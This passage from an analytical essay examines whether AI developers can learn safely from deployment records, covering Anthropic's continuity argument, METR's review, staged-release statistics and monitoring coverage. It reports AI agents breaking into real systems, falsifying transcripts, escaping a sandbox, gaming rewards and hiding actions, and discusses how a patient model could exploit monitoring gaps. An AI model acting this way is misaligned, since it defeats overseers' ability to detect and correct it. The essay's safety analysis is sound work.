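Having only one attempt is also little evidence about the odds of success. Yudkowsky's post cites the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that failed in 1940 and left France no second chance. One reader replied that the German attack was also a single attempt, and it worked. The argument also needs the premise that alignment methods developed on weak systems will probably fail on strong ones.

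### Learning from gradually stronger systems

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputes that premise. In a 2022 reply quoted in the *Irretrievability* discussion, he accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between needing to succeed on the first critical try and being unable to learn from earlier tries. He expects experiments and failures to teach people a lot about alignment, so that much of the work can proceed like ordinary research and development. Sam Marks, another researcher, adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about takeover attempts, which people might catch and study.

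An OpenAI researcher extends the Bob analogy in the discussion of *A non-review*. He argues that there will be many Bobs, who will start as interns and work their way up to managing teams, then running a town and perhaps a province. He thinks disaster could come without warning only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which he considers very unlikely. He expects failures of growing size instead. He says that if people explained these away, humanity would have had many shots and missed them all.

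Another participant objects that an old method can still work in a new setting, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That is true, but an AI, unlike that machine, might have something to gain by behaving differently in the new setting.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states a view like Christiano's as company policy. OpenAI once thought of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers should practise for it by treating weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

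In the same statement, however, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and says the possible harms extend to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may test it only in secure settings or limit it to trusted users. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also promised to change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. OpenAI therefore accepts that learning through release has a limit, but it doesn't explain in either statement how it would recognise that limit before crossing it.

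Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reply differently in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast organisations adopt them. Adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect an AI to have to prove itself in less important work long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience, and they worry that confining AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure. Their argument is strongest for harms that require somebody to give the AI authority, and weaker for an agent that takes access nobody gave it, as several did in 2026.

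Some reviewers of the 2025 book say it neglects the period before superhuman AI. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* says that roughly two-thirds of the book repeats a story from between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI improves itself in a sudden leap. Lawfare's review says the book leaves three questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The length of that period could matter a great deal. One participant in the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on AI risk, guesses that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely, but someone who replied doubts that anyone can model the period with much confidence.

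In July 2026 OpenAI gave an example of the learning it has in mind. It had paused internal use of a new model, built to work for long periods, after the model took unwanted actions without permission. OpenAI turned these failures into tests and changed the model's training and monitoring. It reports that models that did better on the tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is useful evidence that a developer can learn from small failures, though it comes from the developer itself. It is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because OpenAI could switch the model off.

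### Which failures people can undo

A failure can be survivable without being reversible. The deaths in a plane crash cannot be undone, but the industry survives to investigate it. After an AI failure, people may be able to stop the cause of the harm, undo the harm, or at least apply the lesson to the next system.

| Failure | What people can still do | What they cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output | Correct it and retrain the model | Anything a user has already done because of it |
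| A released model that misbehaves on the developer's servers | Withdraw the model and study its records | Harm done before the withdrawal |
| A dangerous model whose weights the developer has published | Improve defences and withhold the next model's weights | The copies, including any that others have modified |
| Help with a biological weapon | Withdraw the model, treat victims and try to contain an outbreak | What the attacker has learned, and the deaths |
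| Loss of control of a model in internal use | Shut it down, if it has not spread or disabled the controls | Possibly everything, if it keeps people from regaining control |

Published weights don't necessarily cause a catastrophe, but they make it impossible to repair the system after a failure. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the developer can warn people but can't remove the ability from every copy. A safety claim for published weights therefore has to cover anything people might later do with them.

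An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon may cause one death or millions. Most outcomes would leave people able to learn from the failure, though only after terrible harm, and the worst might not. With loss of control, the outcome depends heavily on how capable the model is. If a weak agent escapes its test environment, it does little harm and engineers can study what happened, but they might be unable to stop a much stronger agent that behaved the same way.

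Failures of this last kind can happen before the public has access to a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists theft of the weights, misuse by the developer's own staff, and AI agents that pursue unintended goals during internal use or even training. Testing just before release would come too late to prevent any of them.

METR adds that training is much less reversible than deployment. A developer can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But thieves can still steal the weights of a model that nobody is running. Deleting the weights would remove that risk only if no one had already copied them. A developer that plans to learn from each stage of a public release may therefore pass the point where a failure could be irrecoverable before the release begins.

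### What learning is worth if the first failure can be fatal

Suppose the first generation of AI able to cause an irrecoverable failure has a 5 per cent chance of causing one, and developers learn enough from each generation that doesn't fail to cut the next one's risk by 30 per cent. The risks are then 5 per cent, 3.5 per cent, 2.45 per cent and so on. The chance of surviving them all is 0.95 × 0.965 × 0.9755 × …, which approaches 0.844, so the total risk is about 16 per cent, nearly all of it in the first ten generations. If developers learned nothing, the risk over ten generations would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, and the total would keep rising towards certainty.

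Learning helps a great deal in this example, but it can't reduce the 5 per cent risk from the first dangerous generation unless it starts before that generation. Suppose four weaker generations come first, none able to cause an irrecoverable failure, and lessons from each cut the risk by the same 30 per cent. The first dangerous generation then has a risk of 1.2 per cent, and the total risk is about 4 per cent. If the lessons from the weaker generations don't carry over, the total is still 16 per cent. Yudkowsky would start from a much higher figure. Starting from 50 per cent instead of 5, the total would be 34 per cent if the lessons carried over and 87 per cent if they didn't.

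These numbers are only illustrations, and the model behind them leaves out several things:

- Each generation is more capable than the last, which may add risk faster than learning removes it. If the risk grew by 30 per cent per generation from a start of 5 per cent, the total over ten generations would be 93 per cent.
- The risks may share a cause. If the 5 per cent is the chance that the whole approach to alignment is unsound, and an unsound approach would fail at once, surviving the first generation would remove the risk and the total would stay at 5 per cent.
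- Developers can't learn from an irrecoverable failure, so their lessons must come from smaller failures and tests. The model simply assumes that these teach enough.
- Delay has costs too. Wildavsky would want the calculation to include the illnesses and accidents that AI might have prevented.

### Whether small failures come before large ones

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that people can learn from weak systems and might not get a second attempt with a strong one. They disagree about whether small failures reliably come before large ones of the same kind, early enough for people to act on them.

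The OpenAI researcher in the *A non-review* discussion thinks AI failures do leave room to learn from them. He imagines a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually along the series. People would then notice it well before a model could do catastrophic harm. He finds it implausible that one model would develop a secret aim, care only about taking over, and wait for a later model to act on it.

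His opponents reply that a capable AI has a reason not to reveal its aims early, because if it acted on them and failed, people would correct it or shut it down. One of them accepts that an AI might still act with only a 10 per cent chance of success if it expected more powerful rivals to overtake it. Such an AI would fail nine times in ten, giving people a warning, but one that waited for a 95 per cent chance would fail only one time in 20. The chance of a warning therefore depends on how patient the AI is, which people cannot observe directly.

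The events of 2026 support the optimists about one kind of failure. Agents that recklessly pursued an assigned task broke into real systems and did limited damage before any did something much worse. OpenAI's agents also falsified parts of their transcripts, and investigators noticed. This fits Marks's prediction that incompetent deception will come before competent deception, although the record includes only the deceptions that people caught.

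There is no comparable record of failures, small or large, from AI models with concealed plans to take power. A model waiting for its opportunity would leave no such record unless it made a visible mistake, though optimists can read the absence of failures as evidence that current models have no such plans.

Experience with training gives some reason to doubt that a method's failures always grow gradually. One participant in the same discussion notes that a model trained to score well on an imperfect measure often improves at first, then gets worse at what people wanted as training optimises the measure further. The OpenAI researcher accepts that things can get worse with scale but expects people to notice when they do. People seem likely to notice poor answers, which they can check, but it is less certain that they would notice misbehaviour the model has an incentive to hide.

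A falling rate of observed failures is ambiguous for the same reason. Training against those failures may remove their cause or only the visible symptoms. One participant would not let developers build stronger models until current ones had almost no failures on existing safety tests. Another warns that a target of zero would make any fall in the measured rate seem like progress. Developers could partly tell which has happened by keeping some tests out of training. If failures also fell on those tests, training would be more likely to have removed the cause, though a model that recognised the tests could still pass them.

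Small failures would also have to lead to repairs. Suppose that nine in ten potential catastrophes have a smaller precursor, that people recognise nine in ten of those precursors in time, and that they make an adequate repair in nine in ten of those cases. They would then prevent 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the catastrophes, and 27 per cent would still happen. An airline industry with that record could still learn from the crashes it failed to prevent, but an irrecoverable AI failure would leave no opportunity to do so.

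## How AI developers use deployment experience as safety evidence

Some developers already assume, when they argue that a new model is safe, that serious problems in earlier models would have caused visible failures. Anthropic explicitly makes this assumption in its continuity argument. Its confidence in the argument fell during 2026, as its models became more capable and previously unnoticed incidents came to light.

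### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic (2025) tried out the argument in a pilot report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author called it Anthropic's first attempt at a misalignment safety case. Anthropic published a fuller version in February 2026 in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6.

Sabotage here means that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It might falsify the results of safety research, for example. Anthropic worries most about "coherent misaligned goals", meaning a dangerous aim that a model pursues consistently across many situations and tries to hide. It rated the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The continuity argument runs as follows:

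1. People used Opus 4.5 and earlier models very widely, including for fairly high-stakes work.
2. If one of those models had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals, people would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw any.
4. Anthropic's way of making models therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
5. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities, so it is very unlikely to have such goals either.

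Besides making this argument, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 directly, and it argues that the model is not capable enough to hide dangerous goals from those tests. It considers none of these claims sufficient by itself.

But several of the claims rest on the record of Opus 4.5, so they are not independent. Opus 4.5 was bad at scheming subtly when researchers tried to get it to scheme, and from this Anthropic infers that Opus 4.6 could not consistently deceive its testers. Opus 4.5 and earlier models also graded some of the tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusts them as graders mainly because people spent dozens of hours checking their work, but also because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in use. If people had missed a serious problem with Opus 4.5, several parts of the case would weaken together.

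The most informative part of the record may be the comparison between how models behave in testing and in use. Anthropic says that its past models behaved much the same in both, and that faults it saw in use had generally also appeared in testing. A model that faked good behaviour during tests would probably behave differently somewhere in real use. Anthropic accepts that the similarity does not rule out a model that evades detection very consistently.

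### The conditions Anthropic sets

Anthropic says the argument cannot show in advance that all the company's future models will be safe. It applies only if an earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs even though people could see much of what it did and researchers were actively looking for trouble. Anthropic estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers, in-house and outside, are engaged in this search at any time. Even if these conditions are met, someone could change a new model's goals by tampering with its training data.

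Anthropic also lists developments that would cast doubt on applying the February report to a later model, including these:

- Anthropic fine-tunes the new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or the model gains as much as it would from a fivefold increase in computing power.
- The model's reasoning improves by at least as much as frontier models improved in three months of early 2025.
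- Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing in a setting where it could commit sabotage.
- A model that has already been through an alignment audit attempts an egregiously misaligned action that could substantially raise the risk of sabotage.

This list is the closest thing in frontier AI to the FAA's written conditions for service history. It identifies which version the record comes from and limits how far the next version may differ. The main difference is that Anthropic itself wrote the conditions, measures whether its models meet them and decides what to do if they don't.

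Anthropic also states the argument's main weakness. A model whose strategy is to avoid any risk of being caught could do nothing suspicious for many months after release, so its clean record would not be enough to show that it was safe. Anthropic replies that a model at or below the current frontier is very unlikely to adopt this strategy without intermediate failures that reveal the danger. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about this same premise. Anthropic adds that it takes some reassurance from a limited amount of research on what happens inside its recent models.

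### What the argument is worth in numbers

Let *q* be the probability, in an assessor's view before seeing any record, that the old model has dangerous hidden goals. Let *s* be the probability that people would have seen a sign of those goals if the model had them. After a clean record, the assessor's probability that the model has such goals falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *qs*).

The new model may not share the old one's character. Let *c* be the probability that it does. If it does not, assume the assessor has learned nothing about the new model and returns to *q*. The new model's probability of having hidden goals is then *c* times the reduced figure plus (1 − *c*) times *q*. The table uses a *q* of 10 per cent only as an illustration.

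| Chance that people would have seen signs (*s*) | New model certain to be like the old one | 80 per cent likely | 50 per cent likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 2.9 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 0 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

The number of sessions does not appear in the formula. More use of the old model helps only if it raises *s*, and it cannot raise *s* much if the model would misbehave only when given an opportunity that ordinary sessions never offer. The benefit also depends on similarity. If the new model is only 80 per cent likely to be like the old one, even a perfect record for the old model leaves a 2 per cent risk. That figure is optimistic if the new model is much more capable, since the assessor might then start from a risk above 10 per cent.

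### METR's review

METR saw an unredacted version of the report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finished in early March, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was less convinced by the comparison with Opus 4.5, because it thought the changes in scale and training were plausibly large enough that the older model's behaviour could not provide strong assurance.

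METR classed this as a minor issue, meaning one very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. METR still agreed that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals. In effect, it gave *c* a lower value than Anthropic did and relied more on other evidence.

That other evidence had larger problems. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, and was uncertain whether the model was incapable of hiding its goals. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to work autonomously was a survey of 16 staff. Five of them first said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to be able to soon, but none of the 16 held that view after Anthropic followed up with those five.

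METR also found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs of its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It warns that the counts are not directly comparable because it used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. Cheating on a software task is also very different from sabotage. But if the difference is real, a visible kind of misbehavior became more common between two consecutive models that Anthropic considers similar.

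METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its capabilities. An assessor should value this evidence because it comes from Opus 4.6 itself, so nobody has to argue that it applies. But it could not have justified the release, because it did not exist until afterwards. It also covered only about four weeks, since Anthropic had launched the model on 5 February, and some of the break-ins of 2026 went unnoticed for longer than that. An early version of Opus 4.6 had already committed one of the break-ins in January, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew.

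Outsiders can't check the comparison between the two models because Anthropic redacted part of its account of how they differ, to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review. It did not use it, but METR reworded its point about the changes in scale and training to reveal less. METR says that none of its main conclusions depend on the missing details, but those details matter a great deal to anyone else who wants to judge how similar the models are.

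METR was more critical of another Anthropic claim, that the risk from AI that automates research is very low. Anthropic made this claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from February that also covers experience with earlier models. METR wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

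### A larger step to Mythos Preview

Two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, the model scored roughly eight points higher than Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The February list set a limit of three months' progress in reasoning. The index covers more than reasoning, so the comparison is rough, but the new model was probably outside the range the old report was meant to cover.

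In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight than before because the gap in capabilities was larger than between previous releases. It did not say how much less. It thought the argument still provided some evidence, since the aspects of development that matter most for alignment had not changed as much. Overall, it rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

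This was a reasonable way to handle a weaker comparison, and Anthropic applied the same caution to its earlier attempts to train misaligned models on purpose. In those experiments, small changes to its normal training did not easily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. In April, Anthropic said these results were much less reassuring for Mythos Preview because the researchers had used far weaker models.

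Anthropic could rely less on experience with earlier models for Mythos Preview, so it needed more experience with the model itself. It used the model internally first and then gave access to a small set of customers. Anthropic's staff gave the model real work, which probably included opportunities for every kind of sabotage the company was considering, so this use was more relevant than most public chats. The model sometimes ignored instructions in order to get round an obstacle. Automated monitoring also found that it was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of completions (the text a model writes in response to a prompt).

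The limited release reduced the harm that outside use could do, but also the number and variety of situations in which the model was used. Anthropic acknowledges that staff might later give the model new tools that bring out behaviour nobody has seen. A record of use within one company would be weak evidence that a release to everyone would be safe.

Survivability is a bigger difficulty. Anthropic says that some kinds of sabotage involve irreversible actions, and that reviewing transcripts afterwards is unsuitable protection against them. It rates both its monitoring and its security as weak protection against Mythos Preview copying its own weights out of the company. It relies more on the model being unlikely to try and on the damage being limited if it succeeded. The claim that the model is unlikely to try depends partly on continuity, so Anthropic relies more on the argument from experience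 when a mistake might be permanent.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next company-wide report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Mythos 5.

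According to Anthropic, Model 2 was a smaller step from its predecessors than Mythos Preview had been. Based on similarity alone, experience with those predecessors should have counted for more. Anthropic still raised the risk rating because the incidents had made it less certain of its whole assessment. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. Neither rating is quantified, so readers can't tell how large the change was.

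In August the argument depended even more openly on detection. Anthropic assumed that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If so, severe misalignment across many situations would have been visible in earlier models. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims fail if this assumption is wrong.

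In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did not notice its own models breaking into real organisations until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The objection is a good one, but it does not show that the models were good at hiding, since Claude had written down what it was doing. Anthropic's assumption about covert capabilities could therefore be correct and its conclusion still wrong, because a model's actions can go unnoticed when nobody checks, even if the model does not hide them.

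Anthropic monitors some kinds of use more than others. In February it said automated monitoring covered a large majority of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding tool. In March METR recommended raising the coverage from 10 per cent to nearly 100. The two accounts may refer to different dates or ways of counting, but an assessor needs to know what share of transcripts the monitors actually check.

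According to the August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, one monitor reads every completion that includes the model's written reasoning for most internal users of the most common agent tools. Monitors read only 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. Anthropic says that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. A second stage removes most false alarms, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms.

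Anthropic argues that a model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, and that it would be caught at least once. Suppose a monitor has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each attempt it reads. A model that made ten attempts would be caught at least once 99.9 per cent of the time if the monitor read everything, but only about 1 per cent of the time if it read 0.2 per cent of activity where the attempts were made. The argument is therefore weak against a model that finds places with little monitoring, though strong against one that misbehaves carelessly in ordinary places.

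### What the January incident changes

Nobody at Anthropic knew about the January break-in until August, so it would be unfair to say that the company ignored a warning in February. The February argument was also about the models before Opus 4.6, and about one kind of sign, that a model was pursuing a hidden aim. Anthropic had not seen that sign, but it had already reported other bad behaviour. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company's tests had found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly helped, in small ways, with work towards chemical weapons.

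Anthropic interprets the January incident as recklessness in pursuing an assigned task, not as a sign of coherent misaligned goals. If that is right, the statement that nobody had seen signs of such goals remains true.

The incident is stronger evidence against the claim that people would have seen such signs, because nobody noticed it for seven months. An assessor who had put *s* at 90 per cent might reasonably lower it. If *s* is 50 per cent and there is an 80 per cent chance that the new model resembles the old one, the probability of hidden goals in the earlier example rises from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent.

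Anthropic could answer that a drop that large is excessive. The break-in was an isolated event in a test run with an outside partner's equipment, whereas a model with a consistent aim would act on it in many places, including some where users would complain. Anthropic's later search of its transcripts found no worse break-in, which restores some confidence in the old record. These points are fair, but they support a record that someone has gone back and searched, which Anthropic had not yet done in February.

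The incident also exposes a gap in Anthropic's February conditions. An action triggers reconsideration of the report only if the model has been audited and the action could substantially raise the risk of sabotage, so it is unclear whether breaking into an unrelated company would count. An airline regulator would reopen a claim about engines without waiting for an engine failure that nearly caused a crash. A trigger that included any unauthorised entry into a real system would make better use of precursors.

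### OpenAI's use of past deployments

OpenAI's policy of learning from each release, which it calls iterative deployment, is less specific than the continuity argument. It gives a reason to release models gradually but does not establish that any particular model is safe, and OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models may not carry over. The number of exposures is enormous, but detection has been unreliable, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The policy also depends on OpenAI still being able to apply the lesson after each failure.

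OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, uses past deployments more narrowly, as evidence about safeguards. Deployment records support this kind of claim better, because people constantly try to misuse popular models and a developer can count how often its filters stop them. The same filters may also protect several successive models. But only sessions in which somebody seriously tried to get past the safeguard count, and attackers may adapt a method that fails today until it works. An assessor also has to confirm that the safeguard was running.

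Anthropic recently discovered that its classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February 2026, during this period, Anthropic had rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it revised that rating to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes.

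A small gap in a safeguard's coverage can let through more harmful requests than the safeguard misses where it runs. Suppose that a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests it checks but does not run on 1 per cent of traffic, where every harmful request succeeds. If harmful requests are spread evenly across traffic, about 11 in 1,000 succeed, ten of them because of the gap. A developer that measured the filter only where it was running would report a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about one-eleventh of the true rate. The developer could not rely on the lack of any known disaster to reveal the error, because most people who obtain dangerous information don't report it to the developer.

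In September 2026 OpenAI published a post asking for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Such a case would have to address dangers that arise before release, when the model has no deployment record. Its developer could use the records of earlier models and whatever the new model has done so far in training. The earlier records would be subject to the same doubts as Anthropic's continuity argument, and those doubts would grow as training changes the model. A case that was convincing at the start might no longer describe the model a month later, so OpenAI would need to say how much the model may change before a new case is needed.

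## Planning a staged release so that experience can count

In a staged release, a developer widens the use of a system in stages, moving to the next only if the record of the current one supports it. OpenAI and Anthropic both released their most capable models of 2026 in stages. Whether a stage produces usable evidence depends largely on what the developer decides before the stage begins.

### The decisions in order

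1. Name the harm and how much of it is tolerable. A developer can limit the failure rate, for example to one break-in per ten million tasks, or limit the chance of any break-in during the next stage. The rate matters more over a model's whole life, but supporting that one takes 30 million clean tasks. The chance over a single stage is easier to support, and it is what the decision to widen depends on. If nobody could recover from the harm, the developer should count a precursor instead, as the FAA counts single engine shutdowns.
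2. Show from prior evidence that the first stage is safe enough at its small size. The developer can argue that the model is unlikely to fail, or that a failure would do little damage because the model has few permissions. Limited damage is usually easier to show. The drawback is that a model with no internet access earns no credit for tasks that need it.
3. Fix the unit of exposure, the detection method and the stopping rule before release. Live monitoring costs more than reviewing transcripts afterwards, but it can end a task before the harm is done. A rule that stops the release after one event of a named kind is hard to argue with, though it will sometimes stop a good model. Leaving the decision to managers avoids that mistake and exposes them to pressure. The developer should also set the length of the stage in exposures, and then wait for as long as failures usually take to come to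 light.
4. Widen. The developer can add users, permissions or autonomy. Adding them one at a time makes it easier to trace a new problem to its cause, while adding them together is faster.
5. Reset or reduce the credit after each change to the model or its safeguards. Starting again from zero is slow but safe. Carrying over part of the record is faster but requires confidence that the change made nothing worse.
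6. Withdraw credit when a stated condition fails, even if no harm has occurred. The monitor may have been off, for instance, or the users may differ from those the developer expected. Holding the release at its present size is a reasonable response to doubts about the record. A failure of the named kind calls for going back a stage or withdrawing the model.

### How much a clean stage justifies

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how large the next stage can be. They use conservative Bayesian inference with a single prior belief, the probability *P* that the system is free of the fault in question.

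Suppose the system has had *r* clean exposures and the next stage will have *n*. A fault-free system is certain to get through both. A faulty system that fails with probability *q* on each exposure gets through the first *r* with probability (1 − *q*)^*r*, and through all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^(*r*+*n*). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next stage is clean is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*r*+*n*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*r*]

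Nobody knows *q*, so the assessor looks for the value that makes this chance smallest. Let *x* be (1 − *q*)^*r*, the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. If *P* is 0.9 and the next stage is ten times as long as the record, the chance to be minimized is (0.9 + 0.1*x*^11)/(0.9 + 0.1*x*). It equals 1 when *x* is 1, because the fault then never causes a failure, and when *x* is 0, because a faulty system would already have failed. The minimum is in between, where the derivative is zero and *x*^10 × (9.9 + *x*) = 0.9. This gives *x* ≈ 0.781 and a chance of 0.9066/0.9781, or 0.927.

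The worst case is therefore a system that fails about once in 4*r* exposures. It had a 78 per cent chance of producing the clean record but has only an 8 per cent chance of completing a stage ten times as long without failure. This case lowers the overall figure to 92.7 per cent, and no other failure rate or mixture of rates lowers it further. The table gives the corresponding minimum for other prior beliefs and stage lengths.

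| Prior confidence that the system is free of the fault | Next stage a tenth as long as the record | As long as the record | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 99.96 per cent | 99.7 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 99.6 per cent | 97.4 per cent | 92.7 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 99.2 per cent | 94.4 per cent | 85.0 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 97.4 per cent | 82.8 per cent | 59.6 per cent |
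| 10 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 48.1 per cent | 15.7 per cent |

If the next stage is ten times as long as the clean record, nearly all the confidence comes from the prior evidence. With 90 per cent prior confidence, the record raises the chance of completing that stage without failure from at least 90 per cent to at least 92.7 per cent. For an assessor who started from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would put that chance at one in 11. The record makes much more difference for small steps. With the same 90 per cent prior confidence, the chance of a failure is at most 0.4 per cent if the next stage is a tenth as long as the record, compared with 7.3 per cent if it is ten times as long.

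If a monitor catches only half of all failures, 10,000 clean tasks count as about 5,000, and the guarantee for another 10,000 falls from 97.4 to 96.0 per cent.

### From a few aircraft to a fleet

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that this reasoning may explain how aviation regulators come to trust software. A new airliner may make about 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights when they wrote. The test flights cannot support a claim about that many flights, but they may be enough to support one about the first six months of service with a small fleet. Those six months then count as evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. If each stage had ten times as many flights as all those before it, the total would grow elevenfold each time, and five stages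 would take it from 1,000 to more than 62 million. This was a hypothesis about how regulators think, not a description of a written rule, and Rushby and colleagues wanted to ask certifiers whether they found it plausible.

Fast growth shortens the time over which past operation supports confidence in safety. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five automated vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and the assessor is 95 per cent confident of a clean run five times as long. That run would last ten years with the same five vehicles, but only about ten months if the manufacturer starts adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that extends it to more than 15 months. An AI developer can increase the use of a model a thousandfold in days, and after a step that large the earlier record adds almost nothing to the prior confidence.

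It is also hard to believe that a large AI model is free of a fault. Bishop and colleagues think such a belief could be reasonable for a simple safety monitor but generally not for a complex system built on machine learning. An assessor can instead believe that the failure rate is below a very low value. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that an agent breaks into outside systems in fewer than one task in ten million. For a stage of 100,000 tasks, that rate adds at most about a 1 per cent chance of a break-in, so the table is still a fair guide. Over a billion tasks, the same rate would allow up to 100 break-ins, and the table no longer applies.

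A single mishap disproves the belief that the system is fault-free, so the system loses all its credit. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an acceptable system should have no mishaps. After enough use, even an acceptable system will have some, so the assessor then needs a different method.

A staged release lets people stop after the first failures, though it doesn't make a faulty system any less likely to fail eventually. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 tasks and its developer takes a week to notice. If customers give it ten million tasks in the first week, it will fail about 100 times before anyone reacts, compared with about once if the first stage is limited to 100,000 tasks. When the first failure could be irrecoverable, staging loses this benefit, and the decision to release has to rest almost entirely on evidence gathered beforehand.

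### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made one stopping decision about Mythos Preview during training. In February 2026 it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and changed the exercises.

Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour alignment review before staff could use it widely as an agent. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, point out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. An early version escaped from a restricted environment and posted about the exploit on public websites. Another time, the model was supposed to end one evaluation job but shut down others as well. Anthropic acknowledged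 that a short review could do little to test the model on long tasks with network access.

The review was also too short to reveal the rare attempts to conceal such actions. Anthropic's monitoring found these attempts in fewer than one in 500,000 completions, so a reviewer would have needed at least 1.5 million independent completions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

Internal use worked well as a stage, because it revealed the behaviour and gave Anthropic time to change the training. Anthropic then gave the model to a small set of partners, chosen mainly to find and fix software flaws, rather than releasing it generally. But the stages overlapped, because Anthropic had already shared early versions with some outside pilot users before it made some of the corrections that proved most effective. Those corrections changed the model, so the final version had a shorter record of use. All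 the severe incidents involved earlier versions, which is encouraging, but there was also less use of the final version in which one could have occurred.

Staff also widened the model's use informally. Because it seemed reliable, they often gave it more access than earlier models and checked on it less. A plan that tracks only the number of users would miss these changes, even though they affect what a failure could do.

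Anthropic had planned the review in advance, but it improvised corrections for the behaviour that mattered most. It describes the later stages by who had access, not by how many tasks without incident would justify moving to the next stage.

### GPT-6 Astra

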